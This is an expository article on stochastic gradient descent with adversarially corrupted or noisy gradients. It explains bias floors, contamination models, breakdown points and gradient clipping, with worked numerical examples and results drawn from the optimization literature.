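# Stochastic gradient methods with corrupted gradients: the error that remains and what clipping can do about it

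## Gradients, corruption and clipping: the concepts needed

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for finding the lowest point of a function f from noisy measurements of its slope. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the underlying idea in 1951, and most machine-learning models now get their parameters from some variant of it. The method starts from a guess x(0) and repeats one update:

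x(t+1) = x(t) − η g(t)

Here g(t) is a measurement of the gradient ∇f(x(t)), which points in the direction of steepest increase in f, and the step size η sets how far each update moves. The measurements come from the gradient oracle, which takes any point x and returns a random vector whose average is ∇f(x). In machine learning, the oracle usually picks some training examples at random and computes the gradient of the model's error on them.

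In practice, some of the answers may have nothing to do with f. Data sets contain mislabeled records and deliberately planted ones, and in training spread over many machines, a faulty computer can send anything. Since nobody knows in advance what the bad answers will look like, theorists assume that an adversary replaces a share ε of the answers, called the corruption fraction, in the most damaging way. According to *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023), engineers and statisticians have looked for stochastic methods that withstand bad measurements since the 1970s.

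### Curvature and a small example

A stationary point is a point where ∇f(x) = 0, so that an exact gradient step leaves x in place. How fast SGD approaches such a point depends on the curvature of f, which two constants describe. The function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance traveled: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. It is μ-strongly convex, with μ > 0, if it lies above a parabola of curvature μ at every point:

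f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²

For a function with second derivatives, the two conditions together mean that the curvature in every direction lies between μ and L. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimizer x\* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023, *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*). This minimizer is also its only stationary point. Many results also need a bound R on the distance from x(0) to x\*.

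For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + 2x₂² has gradient (x₁, 4x₂), its minimizer at the origin, and constants μ = 1 and L = 4. With exact gradients and η = 0.1, each update multiplies x₁ by 0.9 and x₂ by 0.6. The method converges more slowly along x₁, the flat direction, and needs 44 steps to bring x₁ from 10 to below 0.1. The steep direction, x₂, limits the step size. If η is above 0.5, each update overshoots x₂ = 0 and lands farther from it than before, so the iteration diverges.

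### Noise, corruption and the bias floor

Suppose the oracle adds to the first coordinate a fresh, independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The iterates then never settle, and in the long run x₁ scatters around 0 with standard deviation √(η/(2 − η)), which is 0.23 for η = 0.1 and 0.07 for η = 0.01. Smaller steps reduce the scatter but take longer. With η = 0.01, going from 10 to 0.1 takes 459 steps even without noise. Averaging several of the oracle's answers at the same point also reduces the scatter, since the mean of 100 independent errors is typically a tenth as large as one of them.

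Now suppose an adversary replaces some of the answers, making their average too large by 1 in the first coordinate at every point. The average update is then zero where x₁ + 1 = 0, so the iterates gather around x₁ = −1. A smaller step still reduces their spread but leaves the center at −1. The center shifts because the adversary aims the replacements consistently. Replacements that point in random directions largely cancel and act like extra noise.

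Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, put both effects into one bound. They write each answer as g(t) = ∇f(x(t)) + b(t) + n(t), where b(t) is a bias and n(t) is noise with mean zero. If the bias never has length above β, the noise has mean squared length at most σ², and η is at most 1/L, then their result for a smooth, strongly convex f reduces to

E f(x(T)) − f(x\*) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵀ (f(x(0)) − f(x\*)) + ηLσ²/(2μ) + β²/(2μ)

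where the exponent T is the number of steps. More steps shrink the first term, and smaller steps shrink the noise term. The term β²/(2μ) contains neither T nor η. It is a bound on the bias floor, the part of the final error that stays however many steps the method takes and however small they become. In the example β = 1 and μ = 1, so the bound gives a floor of ½, and f(−1, 0) is exactly ½.

The size of the floor depends on how it is measured. In the example, the gap in function value is ½, while the distance from the minimizer and the length of the remaining gradient are both 1. Authors use all three measures, and only strong convexity lets a reader convert freely among them. Without it, the distance may be unbounded. Ajalloeian and Stich give a one-dimensional convex function whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. A constant error of −2 in its gradient outweighs that slope everywhere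 and drives the iterates to infinity for any step size.

### What the adversary sees and may change

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the weakest of the usual models in 1964. In Huber contamination, each answer is a clean draw with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise it is drawn from a distribution that the adversary chooses. The adversary chooses that distribution without seeing the clean answers, so those that remain are still a fair sample. Merad and Gaïffas adapt the model to SGD by corrupting the answer at each step independently with probability ε and letting the adversary's distribution depend on the current point x(t).

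In the strong contamination model, as defined in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the adversary inspects all n clean samples, then replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that this adversary is stronger than Huber's because it knows the actual sample before acting and can remove points as well as add them.

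An adversary who chooses which clean measurements to remove can shift the sample mean without adding outliers. For example, with ε = 1%, the adversary can replace ten of 1,000 clean measurements of a quantity whose true value is zero. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the ten largest measurements average about 2.7. Replacing them with zeros lowers the sample mean by about 0.027, and nothing in the altered sample looks like an outlier. Huber's adversary cannot do this because it cannot choose which clean measurements are removed. With heavier tails, the ten largest values are larger, so removing them shifts the mean more.

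SGD receives its gradients one after another, so we need a third model of corruption. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (Jiang, Bai and Li, 2026) defines a causal adversary. At each iterate x(t), the oracle draws a clean gradient, which the adversary sees and may replace with any vector. It can do this in at most q of the T steps, so the corruption fraction is ε = q/T. The adversary knows the whole past and the current clean gradient but nothing about future draws, so it knows more than Huber's adversary and less than the strong one. With the 1,000 measurements above, it could replace every value over 2.3 as it arrived, but it would have to choose which values to replace without knowing whether larger ones were still to come. Unlike an adversary that corrupts a fixed sample, it can also influence where later gradients are drawn, because every replacement changes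 the next iterate.

For ordinary samples, an adversary gains less than one might expect from seeing the data before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that an algorithm that withstands an adversary who commits in advance can be made to withstand one who sees the sample. This is done by collecting a larger sample, by a factor polynomial in its original size, and running the algorithm on a random part of it. Their theorem also covers "malicious noise", Leslie Valiant's 1985 model in which samples arrive in sequence and the adversary knows only the past. The extra samples are sometimes unavoidable. When the task is to estimate how many values a uniform distribution can take, an adversary who sees the sample and deletes points raises the number of samples needed from roughly √m to roughly m, where m is the number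 of possible values.

This result doesn't settle the matter for SGD, for two reasons. Blanc and Valiant compare adversaries that are allowed the same edits, so the gap between adding points and swapping them remains. They also assume that samples are drawn independently from one distribution, whereas in SGD the distribution of the next answer depends on the iterate that the earlier answers produced.

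The models also differ in whether the corrupted source keeps a fixed identity. Under Merad and Gaïffas's coin flips, a bad answer at one step gives no information about the next. The causal adversary is also free to choose which steps to corrupt. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) considers corruption in a stored data set, where the adversary acts once, before the optimization starts, and the same bad records come up each time the method returns to them. In distributed training, the bad source may be a Byzantine worker, a machine that can send arbitrary vectors in every round. Its identity is fixed and each message identifies its sender, so the algorithm can keep a record of what each machine has sent, though which machines are bad is unknown at the outset.

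### The breakdown point

Some methods can't guarantee even a finite bias floor. A method's breakdown point is the corruption fraction above which no error bound can be guaranteed. The plain average has a breakdown point of zero. One vector of length 1,000,000 among 1,000 answers moves their average by about 1,000, and the adversary can move it further by choosing a longer vector. Plain SGD has the same weakness, because a single corrupt answer can move x(t) any distance.

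The median of a list of numbers tolerates far more corruption, staying within the range of the clean entries as long as fewer than half of all entries are corrupt. No method can tolerate corruption of half the entries or more, so definitions of contamination usually require ε < ½. A method with a high breakdown point keeps the error finite under heavy corruption, but its floor can still be high. For example, it can tolerate 40% corruption and still settle far from x\*.

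### Two measures of noise

The size of the floor depends on how widely the clean answers scatter, because a wide scatter gives the adversary room to hide. The literature measures this scatter in two ways, often with the same letter. Total noise σ bounds the whole length of the error:

E‖g − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ²

This is the standard assumption in work on clipping, for instance in Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*. Directional noise s bounds the error along any single direction:

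E[(v · (g − ∇f(x)))²] ≤ s² for every vector v of length 1

Gao and colleagues assume this second bound and call its constant σ, following the custom in robust statistics.

If the noise has standard deviation s in each of d perpendicular directions, the squared errors add up to σ² = d·s², so σ = s√d. In 10,000 dimensions, σ = 100s. If the noise lies entirely along one direction, σ = s. In 10,000 dimensions, an error bound proportional to σ may therefore be up to 100 times weaker than the same formula with s, so comparing two theorems requires first checking which constant each one contains.

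In this example, the factor of 100 is also the ratio of a clean error's root-mean-square length, 100s, to its standard deviation along any given direction, s. A corrupt vector of length 100s that points along one fixed direction is therefore about as long as a typical clean error, but its component in that direction is 100 times the standard deviation of the clean errors.

### Clipping

Clipping shortens every gradient that is longer than a threshold λ and keeps its direction:

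clip(g, λ) = g · min(1, λ/‖g‖), with clip(0, λ) = 0

Clipping with λ = 1 shortens the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. Clipped SGD uses the update x(t+1) = x(t) − η clip(g(t), λ), so no single g(t) can move the iterate by more than ηλ. The adversary can still choose any direction for its vectors, but making them longer than λ has no further effect.

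Gradient clipping began as a remedy for exploding gradients, not as a defense against adversaries. Tomas Mikolov used it in 2012 for recurrent neural networks, which process sequences and whose gradients sometimes become enormous. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyzed the problem and proposed clipping the gradient's norm. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues built clipping into differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. Their method clips each example's gradient, then adds enough random noise to mask that example's contribution.

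Another reason to clip gradients is that their noise can be heavy-tailed, with extreme values so frequent that its variance is infinite and σ as defined above does not exist. Jiang and colleagues assume only that E‖g − ∇f(x)‖ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2. A clipped gradient has length at most λ, so its variance is always finite, but clipping biases the gradient even when there is no adversary.

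Clipping remains routine in the training of language models. All the language models in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) were trained with a clipping threshold of 1.0, as was the model in *OPEN-1B* (2026). In the OPEN-1B run, clipping acted on only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up phase, so it served mainly as a safeguard against rare large gradients. Two batches in the whole run produced gradients longer than 5 (5.78 and 6.88), and each time the training program also skipped five updates.

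When gradients are clipped matters as much as the threshold. Language-model training usually clips once, after averaging over the batch. Suppose a batch holds 99 clean gradients of length 1 and one corrupt gradient of length 10,000. Their average has a length of about 100 and points almost exactly in the direction the adversary chose, so clipping it to length 1 still leaves a full-sized step in that direction. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging limits the corrupt one's contribution to the average to at most 0.01.

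Even then, clipping depends only on a vector's length. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, a threshold of λ = 100s matches the typical length of the clean noise. The corrupt vector along one fixed direction also has length 100s, so clipping does not shorten it.

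## How corrupted gradients move the point where the iteration settles

SGD settles where its average update is zero, and consistent corruption shifts that point by changing the average. Suppose that each answer is clean with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from an adversary, whose vectors average a(x) at the point x. The average answer is then

(1 − ε)∇f(x) + ε a(x)

and it is zero where

∇f(x) = −(ε/(1 − ε)) a(x)

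The true minimizer x\* solves this equation only if a(x\*) = 0. If the adversary sends the same vector a everywhere, the average answer is 1 − ε times the gradient of f(x) + (ε/(1 − ε))⟨a, x⟩. This function is f plus a linear term, so it has the same curvature as f. If f is strongly convex, the new function also has exactly one minimizer. SGD converges to it as smoothly as it would have converged to x\*, so a stable run is not evidence that SGD has found x\*.

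If nothing limits the length of a, the adversary can choose where the iteration ends. To bring it to a point z, the adversary sends a = −((1 − ε)/ε)∇f(z) in place of every gradient it corrupts. With ε = 0.01, this vector is 99 times as long as the gradient at z.

If a(x) never has length above A, the true gradient at the settling point has length at most εA/(1 − ε). A μ-strongly convex function satisfies ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ‖x − x\*‖, so the distance from the minimizer is at most

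εA/((1 − ε)μ)

Clipping every answer at a threshold λ guarantees such a limit, with A = λ. The bound also holds if the adversary changes the vector from place to place. At distance r from x\*, the clean answers pull inward with strength at least (1 − ε)μr, while the corrupt ones push outward with strength at most εA. Beyond the bound, the inward pull is stronger. The adversary can keep the iterate circling inside that radius, but cannot hold it outside if the step size is small.

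### Steep and flat directions

The curvature μ in the denominator strongly affects both the shift and the loss. Take f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + 0.005x₂², which has curvature 1 along x₁ and 0.01 along x₂, and let ε = 0.01 and A = 1. If the adversary sends (1, 0), the iteration settles at x₁ = −0.0101, where the loss is about 0.00005 above the minimum. If it sends (0, 1), the iteration settles at x₂ = −1.01, where the loss is about 0.005 above the minimum. The true gradient has length 0.0101 at both points. In general, if the true gradient where the iteration settles has length r and lies along a direction of curvature h, that point is r/h from the minimum and its loss is r²/(2h) above the minimum. An adversary that can only send vectors of limited length therefore raises the loss most by sending them along the flattest direction.

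The shift along a flat direction also takes longer to build up. With η = 1, the average iterate reaches its new position along x₁ almost at once but needs about 70 steps to cover half of the shift along x₂. A short run can therefore avoid most of the shift, but it leaves error along x₂ because even clean SGD would not yet have converged there.

### Why smaller steps, averaging and larger batches leave the shift

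Along a direction with constant curvature h, suppose the average answer is wrong by b and the noise has standard deviation s. In the long run, the iterate has mean −b/h and standard deviation

s √(η/(h(2 − ηh)))

relative to the minimizer. The step size appears only in the second quantity. Along the flat direction above, with s = 1, the standard deviation is 7.1 for η = 1 and 0.07 for η = 0.0001, while the mean stays near −1. Averaging the iterates over a long run removes the scatter as well, and the average converges to −b/h.

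With the larger step size, a shift of 1 would go unnoticed in a scatter of 7. Ajalloeian and Stich observed the same effect when they added a constant error to the gradients of a badly conditioned least-squares problem in ten dimensions. Without noise, an error of 0.001 determined the final accuracy. With noise of variance 1, the noise determined it instead, and only a larger error of 0.1 still had a visible effect. Corruption may therefore become visible only after the noise is reduced.

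Larger batches have the same limitation, because they reduce the noise but leave the mean of the batch average at (1 − ε)∇f(x) + ε a(x). Batching also spreads the corruption over more steps. With ε = 0.01 and one gradient per step, about 1% of steps use a corrupt vector at full size. With batches of 100, about 63% of steps include at least one corrupt vector, scaled down to a hundredth of its size. Lobanov and Gasnikov (2025), in *Power of Generalized Smoothness in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, derive an error bound for SGD that clips the batch average. The batch size divides the noise term in their bound but does not affect two other terms, one proportional to the bias and one to its square.

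If the corrupt vectors can have any length, averaging over a larger batch does not help, because one corrupt vector can ruin the average and a larger batch is more likely to contain one. Scheinberg and Xie (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Optimization with Unreliable Inputs*, calculate that when 5% of a data set consists of outliers, a batch of 32 examples is free of them only about 19% of the time. They therefore use estimates of the function value alongside the gradients. If the loss on each example is bounded, a single outlier can change the average loss only slightly, and a batch of 32 contains five or more outliers only about 2% of the time. For line-search and trust-region methods that use such estimates, they prove bounds on the number of iterations that hold even when more than half of the gradient estimates are arbitrary. This is consistent with the limit of one half on the breakdown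 point, because the function values are a second source of information and most of them must be reasonably accurate.

### The general theorem for non-convex functions

Most machine-learning objectives are not convex, so there may be no single minimizer from which to measure a shift. Ajalloeian and Stich therefore bound the length of the true gradient. As before, they split each answer into the gradient, a bias b and zero-mean noise n, but they now let both errors grow with the gradient:

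‖b(x)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(x)‖² + β², with 0 ≤ m < 1

E‖n(x)‖² ≤ M‖∇f(x) + b(x)‖² + σ²

If f is L-smooth and η ≤ 1/((M + 1)L), the average of E‖∇f(x(t))‖² over the first T steps is at most

2F/((1 − m)ηT) + ηLσ²/(1 − m) + β²/(1 − m)

where F is the difference between f(x(0)) and the lowest value of f. As in the strongly convex bound, the first term is the optimization error, which more steps shrink, the second is the noise, which smaller steps shrink, and the third is the squared bias, which neither affects.

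The proof rests on what happens in one step. For M = 0, smoothness implies that the expected change in f is at most

−(η/2)‖∇f(x)‖² + (η/2)‖b(x)‖² + (η²L/2)σ²

A step therefore lowers f on average when the squared gradient exceeds the squared bias plus ηLσ². Summing these changes over T steps gives the theorem, because f cannot fall by more than F in total.

The theorem applies to an adversary who replaces a share ε of the answers. The bias is then b(x) = ε(a(x) − ∇f(x)), since each replacement also removes a clean gradient. If a(x) has length at most A, the condition on the bias holds with m = ε and β² = ε²A²/(1 − ε). The last term of the theorem becomes (εA/(1 − ε))², which equals the squared gradient at the settling point derived above, so the theorem is tight for this kind of corruption. Ajalloeian and Stich also show that it is tight for any m and β, by constructing a biased oracle under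 which every resting point has a squared gradient of β²/(1 − m).

The constant m accounts for some large errors that do no lasting harm. When β = 0, the bias shrinks along with the gradient, and SGD still reaches a stationary point, only more slowly. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier using only the largest 1% of each gradient's coordinates, and the training error still fell to the level of ordinary SGD.

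A small bias can also matter little for a long time. To bring the noise term down to β², the step size must be about β²/(Lσ²), which then requires on the order of LFσ²/β⁴ steps. With β = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, that is around 100 million steps. Until then, noise and unfinished optimization contribute more to the bound than the bias does.

The theorem does not limit how far the iterate moves. For example, f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² has two minimizers, at −1 and 1, and its slope between 0 and 1 has magnitude at most 0.385. A constant error of 0.3 moves the resting point near 1 only to about 0.79. An error of 0.4 removes that resting point, and the iterate moves to about −1.16, near the other minimizer. The true gradient there has length 0.4, as the fixed-point equation requires. With ε = 0.01, an error of 0.4 requires a corrupt vector of length about 40.

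### A bounded error in every gradient

The bias can also come from small corruptions in every gradient. In distributed training, for instance, clients may alter their gradients to protect private data. Sangsiri and Tao (2026) study this case in *Distributed Learning with Adversarial Gradient Perturbations* for smooth convex functions that need not be strongly convex. Each reported gradient may differ from the true gradient by any vector of length at most β. If the minimizer lies within a known distance R of the starting point, the smallest gap from the minimum function value that an algorithm can guarantee is between ½βR and 5βR.

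The lower limit comes from two functions of one variable. The first is zero up to −R and then curves upward into a line of slope β. The second is its mirror image. Neither function's slope exceeds β in absolute value, so an oracle that always returns zero stays within the permitted error for both. No algorithm can distinguish the functions using this oracle, so whatever point it returns, at least one of them is ½βR or more above its minimum there.

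To achieve a gap of 5βR, Sangsiri and Tao run gradient descent with step size 1/(2L) and stop once an answer is shorter than 4β. Until then, the error is too small to reverse an answer's direction, and every step lowers f. When the method stops, the true gradient is shorter than 5β, so by convexity the gap is at most 5β times the distance to the minimizer. Without a known R, no finite number of queries guarantees any gap, even with exact gradients, because the minimizer could lie arbitrarily far down a constant slope.

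Averaging over more clients does not reduce the error if the clients' errors all point in the same direction, because the mean of many errors of length β can then also have length β. In experiments on three public data sets, Sangsiri and Tao also compared directions of error. Errors that lengthened the gradient sped up the descent, because the step size from the theory was conservative. When β was relatively large, errors in one fixed direction made the loss fall and then rise as the iterate drifted past the minimizer. The iterate settled where the true gradient equaled the error.

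### Faster methods and accumulated error

Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to LR² divided by the desired accuracy. Yurii Nesterov's fast gradient method of 1983 needs about the square root of that number, which is the best possible with exact gradients (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*). Nesterov's method is faster because it combines information from earlier steps, so it can also carry earlier errors forward.

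Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov (2011), in *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle*, measured this effect. Their oracle returns an approximate value v and an approximate gradient g at a point y such that, for every x,

0 ≤ f(x) − v − ⟨g, x − y⟩ ≤ (L/2)‖x − y‖² + δ

With δ = 0 this is the usual condition for a smooth convex function. After k steps, the gap in function value is at most LR²/(2k) + δ for plain gradient descent, and at most

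4LR²/((k + 1)(k + 2)) + (k + 3)δ/3

for the fast method. With L = R = 1 and δ = 0.001, the second bound reaches its lowest value of about 0.015 after 27 steps and climbs back to 0.33 by step 1,000. The bound for the plain method is 0.0015 by then. Devolder and colleagues also prove that some accumulation is unavoidable in this model. If a method's error with exact gradients falls as 1/kᵖ, the contribution of δ must grow at least as fast as kᵖ⁻¹.

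This model implies that the gradient error has length at most √(2δL), but not every bounded error fits the model. An error of fixed length and direction changes ⟨g, x − y⟩ by an amount that grows with the distance between x and y, so no constant δ can account for it on an unbounded domain. For strongly convex functions with a bound β on the gradient error, the fast methods do better than the 2011 result suggests. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) explains that an earlier lower bound seemed to imply that acceleration must multiply the floor by √κ, where κ = L/μ. A method published in 2021 avoided this factor by restarting repeatedly and limiting its movements. Gaucher and colleagues obtain a floor of order β²/μ, the same as for gradient descent, with a simpler accelerated method that needs no restarts.

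They also allow an error proportional to the gradient, provided the ratio is at most of order κ^(−1/4). Vasin, Tyurin and Gasnikov (2026), in *Adaptive First-Order Methods with Composite Gradient Error*, reach the same threshold and show what happens above it. They assume that the error has length at most α‖∇f(x)‖ + δ, where δ now bounds a gradient error. For α up to ⅓, their method needs a number of steps proportional to the larger of √κ and 9α²κ, so its advantage over gradient descent disappears gradually as α grows. The floor is at most 57δ²/μ for every α in this range.

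When batches are large enough for noise to be negligible, corruption of a share ε fits this model with α = ε and δ = εA. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, κ is 100, and the full speed-up remains for ε up to about 0.1. However, the guaranteed floor for ε = 0.01 and A = 1 is 0.57, about 110 times the actual loss of 0.005. Bounds of this kind are reliable for estimating how the error scales with ε and μ, but much less so for estimating its size.

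Worst-case theory can also be too pessimistic about particular methods. *Empirical and computer-aided robustness analysis of long-step and accelerated methods* (2025) includes experiments with errors that are proportional to the gradient and always point away from the minimizer. Gradient descent with some very long steps became highly inaccurate. The fast gradient method worked well even with large errors, which the theory did not predict.

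### When changing errors cancel and when they add up

So far the error has mostly been constant. The effect of a varying error depends on how long the error at each step continues to affect the iterate. Along a direction of curvature h, an error b(t) in the gradient at step t moves the iterate by −ηb(t), and each later step multiplies that displacement by 1 − ηh. The total displacement is therefore a weighted sum of past errors that reaches back about 1/(ηh) steps. For η = 1, this is one step along the steep direction of the example and 100 steps along the flat one.

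The table gives the displacement along the flat direction, in the long run, for an error of size 0.01 whose sign follows different patterns.

| Sign of the error | Displacement |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 |
| Reverses every 1,000 steps | up to 1.00 |
| Reverses every 100 steps | up to 0.46 |
| Random at each step | typically 0.07 |
| Reverses every 10 steps | up to 0.05 |
| Reverses at every step | 0.005 |

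Errors cancel if they change sign many times within the iteration's memory, meaning the recent steps that still affect the current iterate. If that memory is much shorter than 1,000 steps, an adversary who reverses direction every 1,000 steps pushes the iterate almost as far off as one who never reverses, even though its errors average out to zero over the whole run. Smaller steps lengthen the memory, so they help against errors that eventually reverse.

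The bounds of Devolder and colleagues treat varying errors differently, because they depend only on the size of each error and don't let errors cancel. For plain gradient descent with a constant step size, the floor is the average of the individual δ's, so one bad step in a long run has little effect. The fast method's bound adds up the δ's, weighting the one at step i of k by roughly (i/k)², so late errors count almost in full. When the user controls the accuracy, as in a simulation that can run for longer, it makes sense to spend more effort on the steps that matter most. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Accelerated Methods With Inexact Oracle Under Absolute Error Bound* (Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh, 2024) works out the best such schedule for two accelerated methods, keeping the accumulated error below the part of the bound that vanishes.

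An adversary can also do more damage by choosing when to corrupt gradients. Suppose it may replace 1% of the gradients in a run of 10,000 steps, and makes all 100 replacements in the last 100 steps. With η = 1 and A = 1, each replacement moves the iterate by 1, and no clean gradients arrive in between to pull it back. The run ends 100 units from the minimizer along the flat direction, compared with 1.01 when the same number of replacements arrive at random. The distance bound at the start of this section assumed random arrival, so it does not apply here. Averaging all the iterates reduces the displacement to 0.5, or to about 1.5 if the burst comes in the middle of the run. Letting the step size fall linearly to zero also reduces the effect of a final burst to 0.5, but a burst roughly 1,000 steps before the end still moves the last iterate by about 6.

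Several papers study adversaries that spread a limited amount of error over time. *Gradient Descent* (Chang, Nabiei and colleagues, 2022) derives step sizes for functions whose squared gradient is at least 2μ times the gap in function value, a condition weaker than strong convexity. It limits the adversary's cumulative error at every step, so the adversary cannot use all of its error at the start. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors* (Gösgens and Van Parys, 2025) removes that restriction. It considers convex functions with kinks, whose slopes never exceed a constant ℓ, and lets the adversary choose any errors e(t) whose squared norms ‖e(t)‖² sum to at most γ² over N steps.

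When the gradients are exact, the standard method, which takes constant steps and averages the iterates, has a gap of at most ℓR/√(N + 1). Gösgens and Van Parys construct a function on which corrupted gradients leave this method with a gap of at least γ²R/(8ℓ√(N + 1)), so the damage grows with the square of the error budget γ. The step sizes they propose keep the gap below (ℓ + γ)R/√(N + 1), which is close to the best possible for methods that only move against the gradients they have received. With ℓ = R = 1, γ = 30 and about 10,000 steps, the standard method can end with a gap above 1.1, which is larger than the gap at any permitted starting point, while the new step sizes keep it below about 0.31.

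The standard method and the new schedule give different weights to each gradient. In the standard method, the gradient at step t affects the final average in proportion to N − t, so the earliest gradients count most, and without a lower bound on the curvature, later steps are not guaranteed to correct their errors. The new schedule takes smaller steps early on and larger ones later.

For a fixed budget γ, the bound still goes to zero as N grows. But if an adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of the gradients with errors of length A, then γ² = εNA², so the budget grows with N. The bound then levels off near RA√ε, and it goes to zero only if corruption becomes rarer or weaker as the run goes on.

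## The bias that clipping creates without an adversary

Clipping limits how far a corrupt gradient can push the iterate, but it also shortens long clean gradients. This only slows the method down if the oracle returns exact gradients, but when the clean gradients are noisy, clipping can move the point where the iteration settles, even without an adversary.

### Exact gradients: a delay

Clipping an exact gradient can shorten it but doesn't change its direction, so each step still leads downhill. Near a stationary point the gradient becomes shorter than the threshold λ, and from then on clipping has no effect. On f(x) = ½x² with step size η = 0.1, getting from 10 to below 0.1 takes 112 steps with λ = 1, compared with 44 without clipping. The clipped iterate moves 0.1 per step for the first 90 steps, until it reaches 1, and then needs another 22.

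For an L-smooth function and a step size of at most 1/(9L), Koloskova and colleagues prove that the average gradient length over T steps is at most of order

√(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTλ)

where F is again the difference between f(x(0)) and the lowest value of f. The second term is the cost of clipping. If λ is at least √(F/(ηT)), which is roughly the accuracy that T steps can reach, clipping at most doubles the bound. For strongly convex functions, clipping adds at most on the order of (R/(ηλ)) · min(√(L/μ), LR/λ) steps, however accurate the final answer has to be. Some delay is unavoidable, because a clipped step covers a distance of at most ηλ.

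Clipping can even speed up convergence by allowing larger steps. A single curvature bound L has to hold even in the most sharply curved region of f, which the iterate may leave early. Koloskova and colleagues therefore also consider functions whose curvature is at most L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖, for which the largest safe step size is of order 1/(L₀ + λL₁). They tested this with logistic regression and exact gradients on w1a, a public classification data set. For each threshold λ, they looked for the step size that reduced the gradient length to 0.01 fastest. The best step size was 16 without clipping, 133 for λ = 0.1 and 1,842 for λ = 0.001, and convergence became faster overall.

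### Noisy gradients: a different destination

With noisy gradients, the iteration settles where the clipped gradients average to zero. Their average generally differs from what clipping the average gradient would give, because clipping shortens some gradients more than others.

Koloskova and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. For σ = 1, the loss is (x + 4)²/2 with probability 0.067 and x²/2 otherwise, so the oracle returns x + 4 or x. The average gradient is x + 0.268, so the true minimum is at x = −0.268. There the oracle usually returns −0.268 and occasionally 3.732. Weighted by their probabilities, these gradients become −0.25 and 0.25, which cancel.

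Clipping at λ = 1 does not change the common gradient but cuts the rare one from 3.732 to 1, so the rare gradient's contribution to the average falls from 0.25 to 0.067. The average update then moves x to the right until the common gradient is small enough to balance the clipped rare one. This happens at x = −0.072, where the true gradient is 0.196. As with a consistent adversary, taking more steps or smaller steps does not bring the iterate back to −0.268. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the answers would have to send vectors of length 19 to cause the same error in SGD without clipping.

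Raising λ to 2 reduces the remaining gradient to 0.124, and raising it to 3 reduces it to 0.053. From λ = 3.73 onward, the bias is zero. Lowering λ moves the resting point toward 0, the minimizer of the more common loss. When λ is very small, the iteration depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient and settles near the median of the individual minimizers instead of their mean. The median ignores a rare outcome however extreme it is, which is useful if an adversary produced the outcome but harmful if it is genuine.

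### How large the bias can be

A short calculation shows how the bias depends on σ and λ. At a stationary point the gradient consists only of noise. If the noise vector has length r > λ, clipping removes a length of r − λ. Since (r − 2λ)² is never negative,

r − λ ≤ r²/(4λ)

The mean of r² is at most σ², so the average clipped gradient at a stationary point has length at most σ²/(4λ). The two sides are equal only for r = 2λ, so the most damaging noise consists of rare errors twice as long as the threshold. Clipping removes less from shorter errors, and longer errors must be rarer for the same σ.

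Koloskova and colleagues use noise of this kind to prove two lower bounds. For every λ ≤ 2σ, there is a function on which the true gradient has length at least σ/12 wherever clipped SGD can settle. For λ ≥ 2σ, the corresponding bound is σ²/(6λ). The preprint gives the range λ ≤ 2σ for both bounds, but the proof of the second requires λ ≥ 2σ. With σ = 1 and λ = 10, the construction replaces the rare loss with (x + 20)²/2, which appears about once in 400 steps, and the true gradient is 0.025 where clipped SGD settles.

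The function in these bounds depends on λ. For the original two-outcome loss, a threshold of 4 removes the bias. But someone who knows only σ cannot choose a fixed λ that is guaranteed to remove it, because rarer and larger errors could have the same σ.

Their upper bound has the same form. For an L-smooth function, which need not be convex, and η ≤ 1/(9L), the smallest expected gradient length during T steps is at most a constant times

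min(σ, σ²/λ) + σ√(ηL) + √(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTλ)

The first term is the bias floor, and the lower bounds show that no analysis can improve it by more than a constant factor. The second term comes from noise and the third from unfinished optimization, as in ordinary SGD. The fourth is the delay caused by clipping large gradients.

The floor stops growing once λ falls below σ, because even heavily clipped gradients make progress when the true gradient is long. Suppose λ is at most 4σ and the true gradient is at least 6σ long. The noise is longer than 3σ with probability at most 1/9. When the noise is no longer than 3σ, the clipped vector has a component of at least λ/4 along the true gradient. Even if the clipped vector has length λ and points opposite the true gradient whenever the noise is longer, the average component is at least λ/9.

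For λ ≥ 4σ, the proof treats clipping as a biased oracle. When the true gradient is shorter than λ/2, clipping acts only if the noise is longer than λ/2, which has probability at most 4σ²/λ². From this, Koloskova and colleagues show that the squared bias is at most

8σ⁴/λ² + 32(σ⁴/λ⁴)‖∇f(x)‖²

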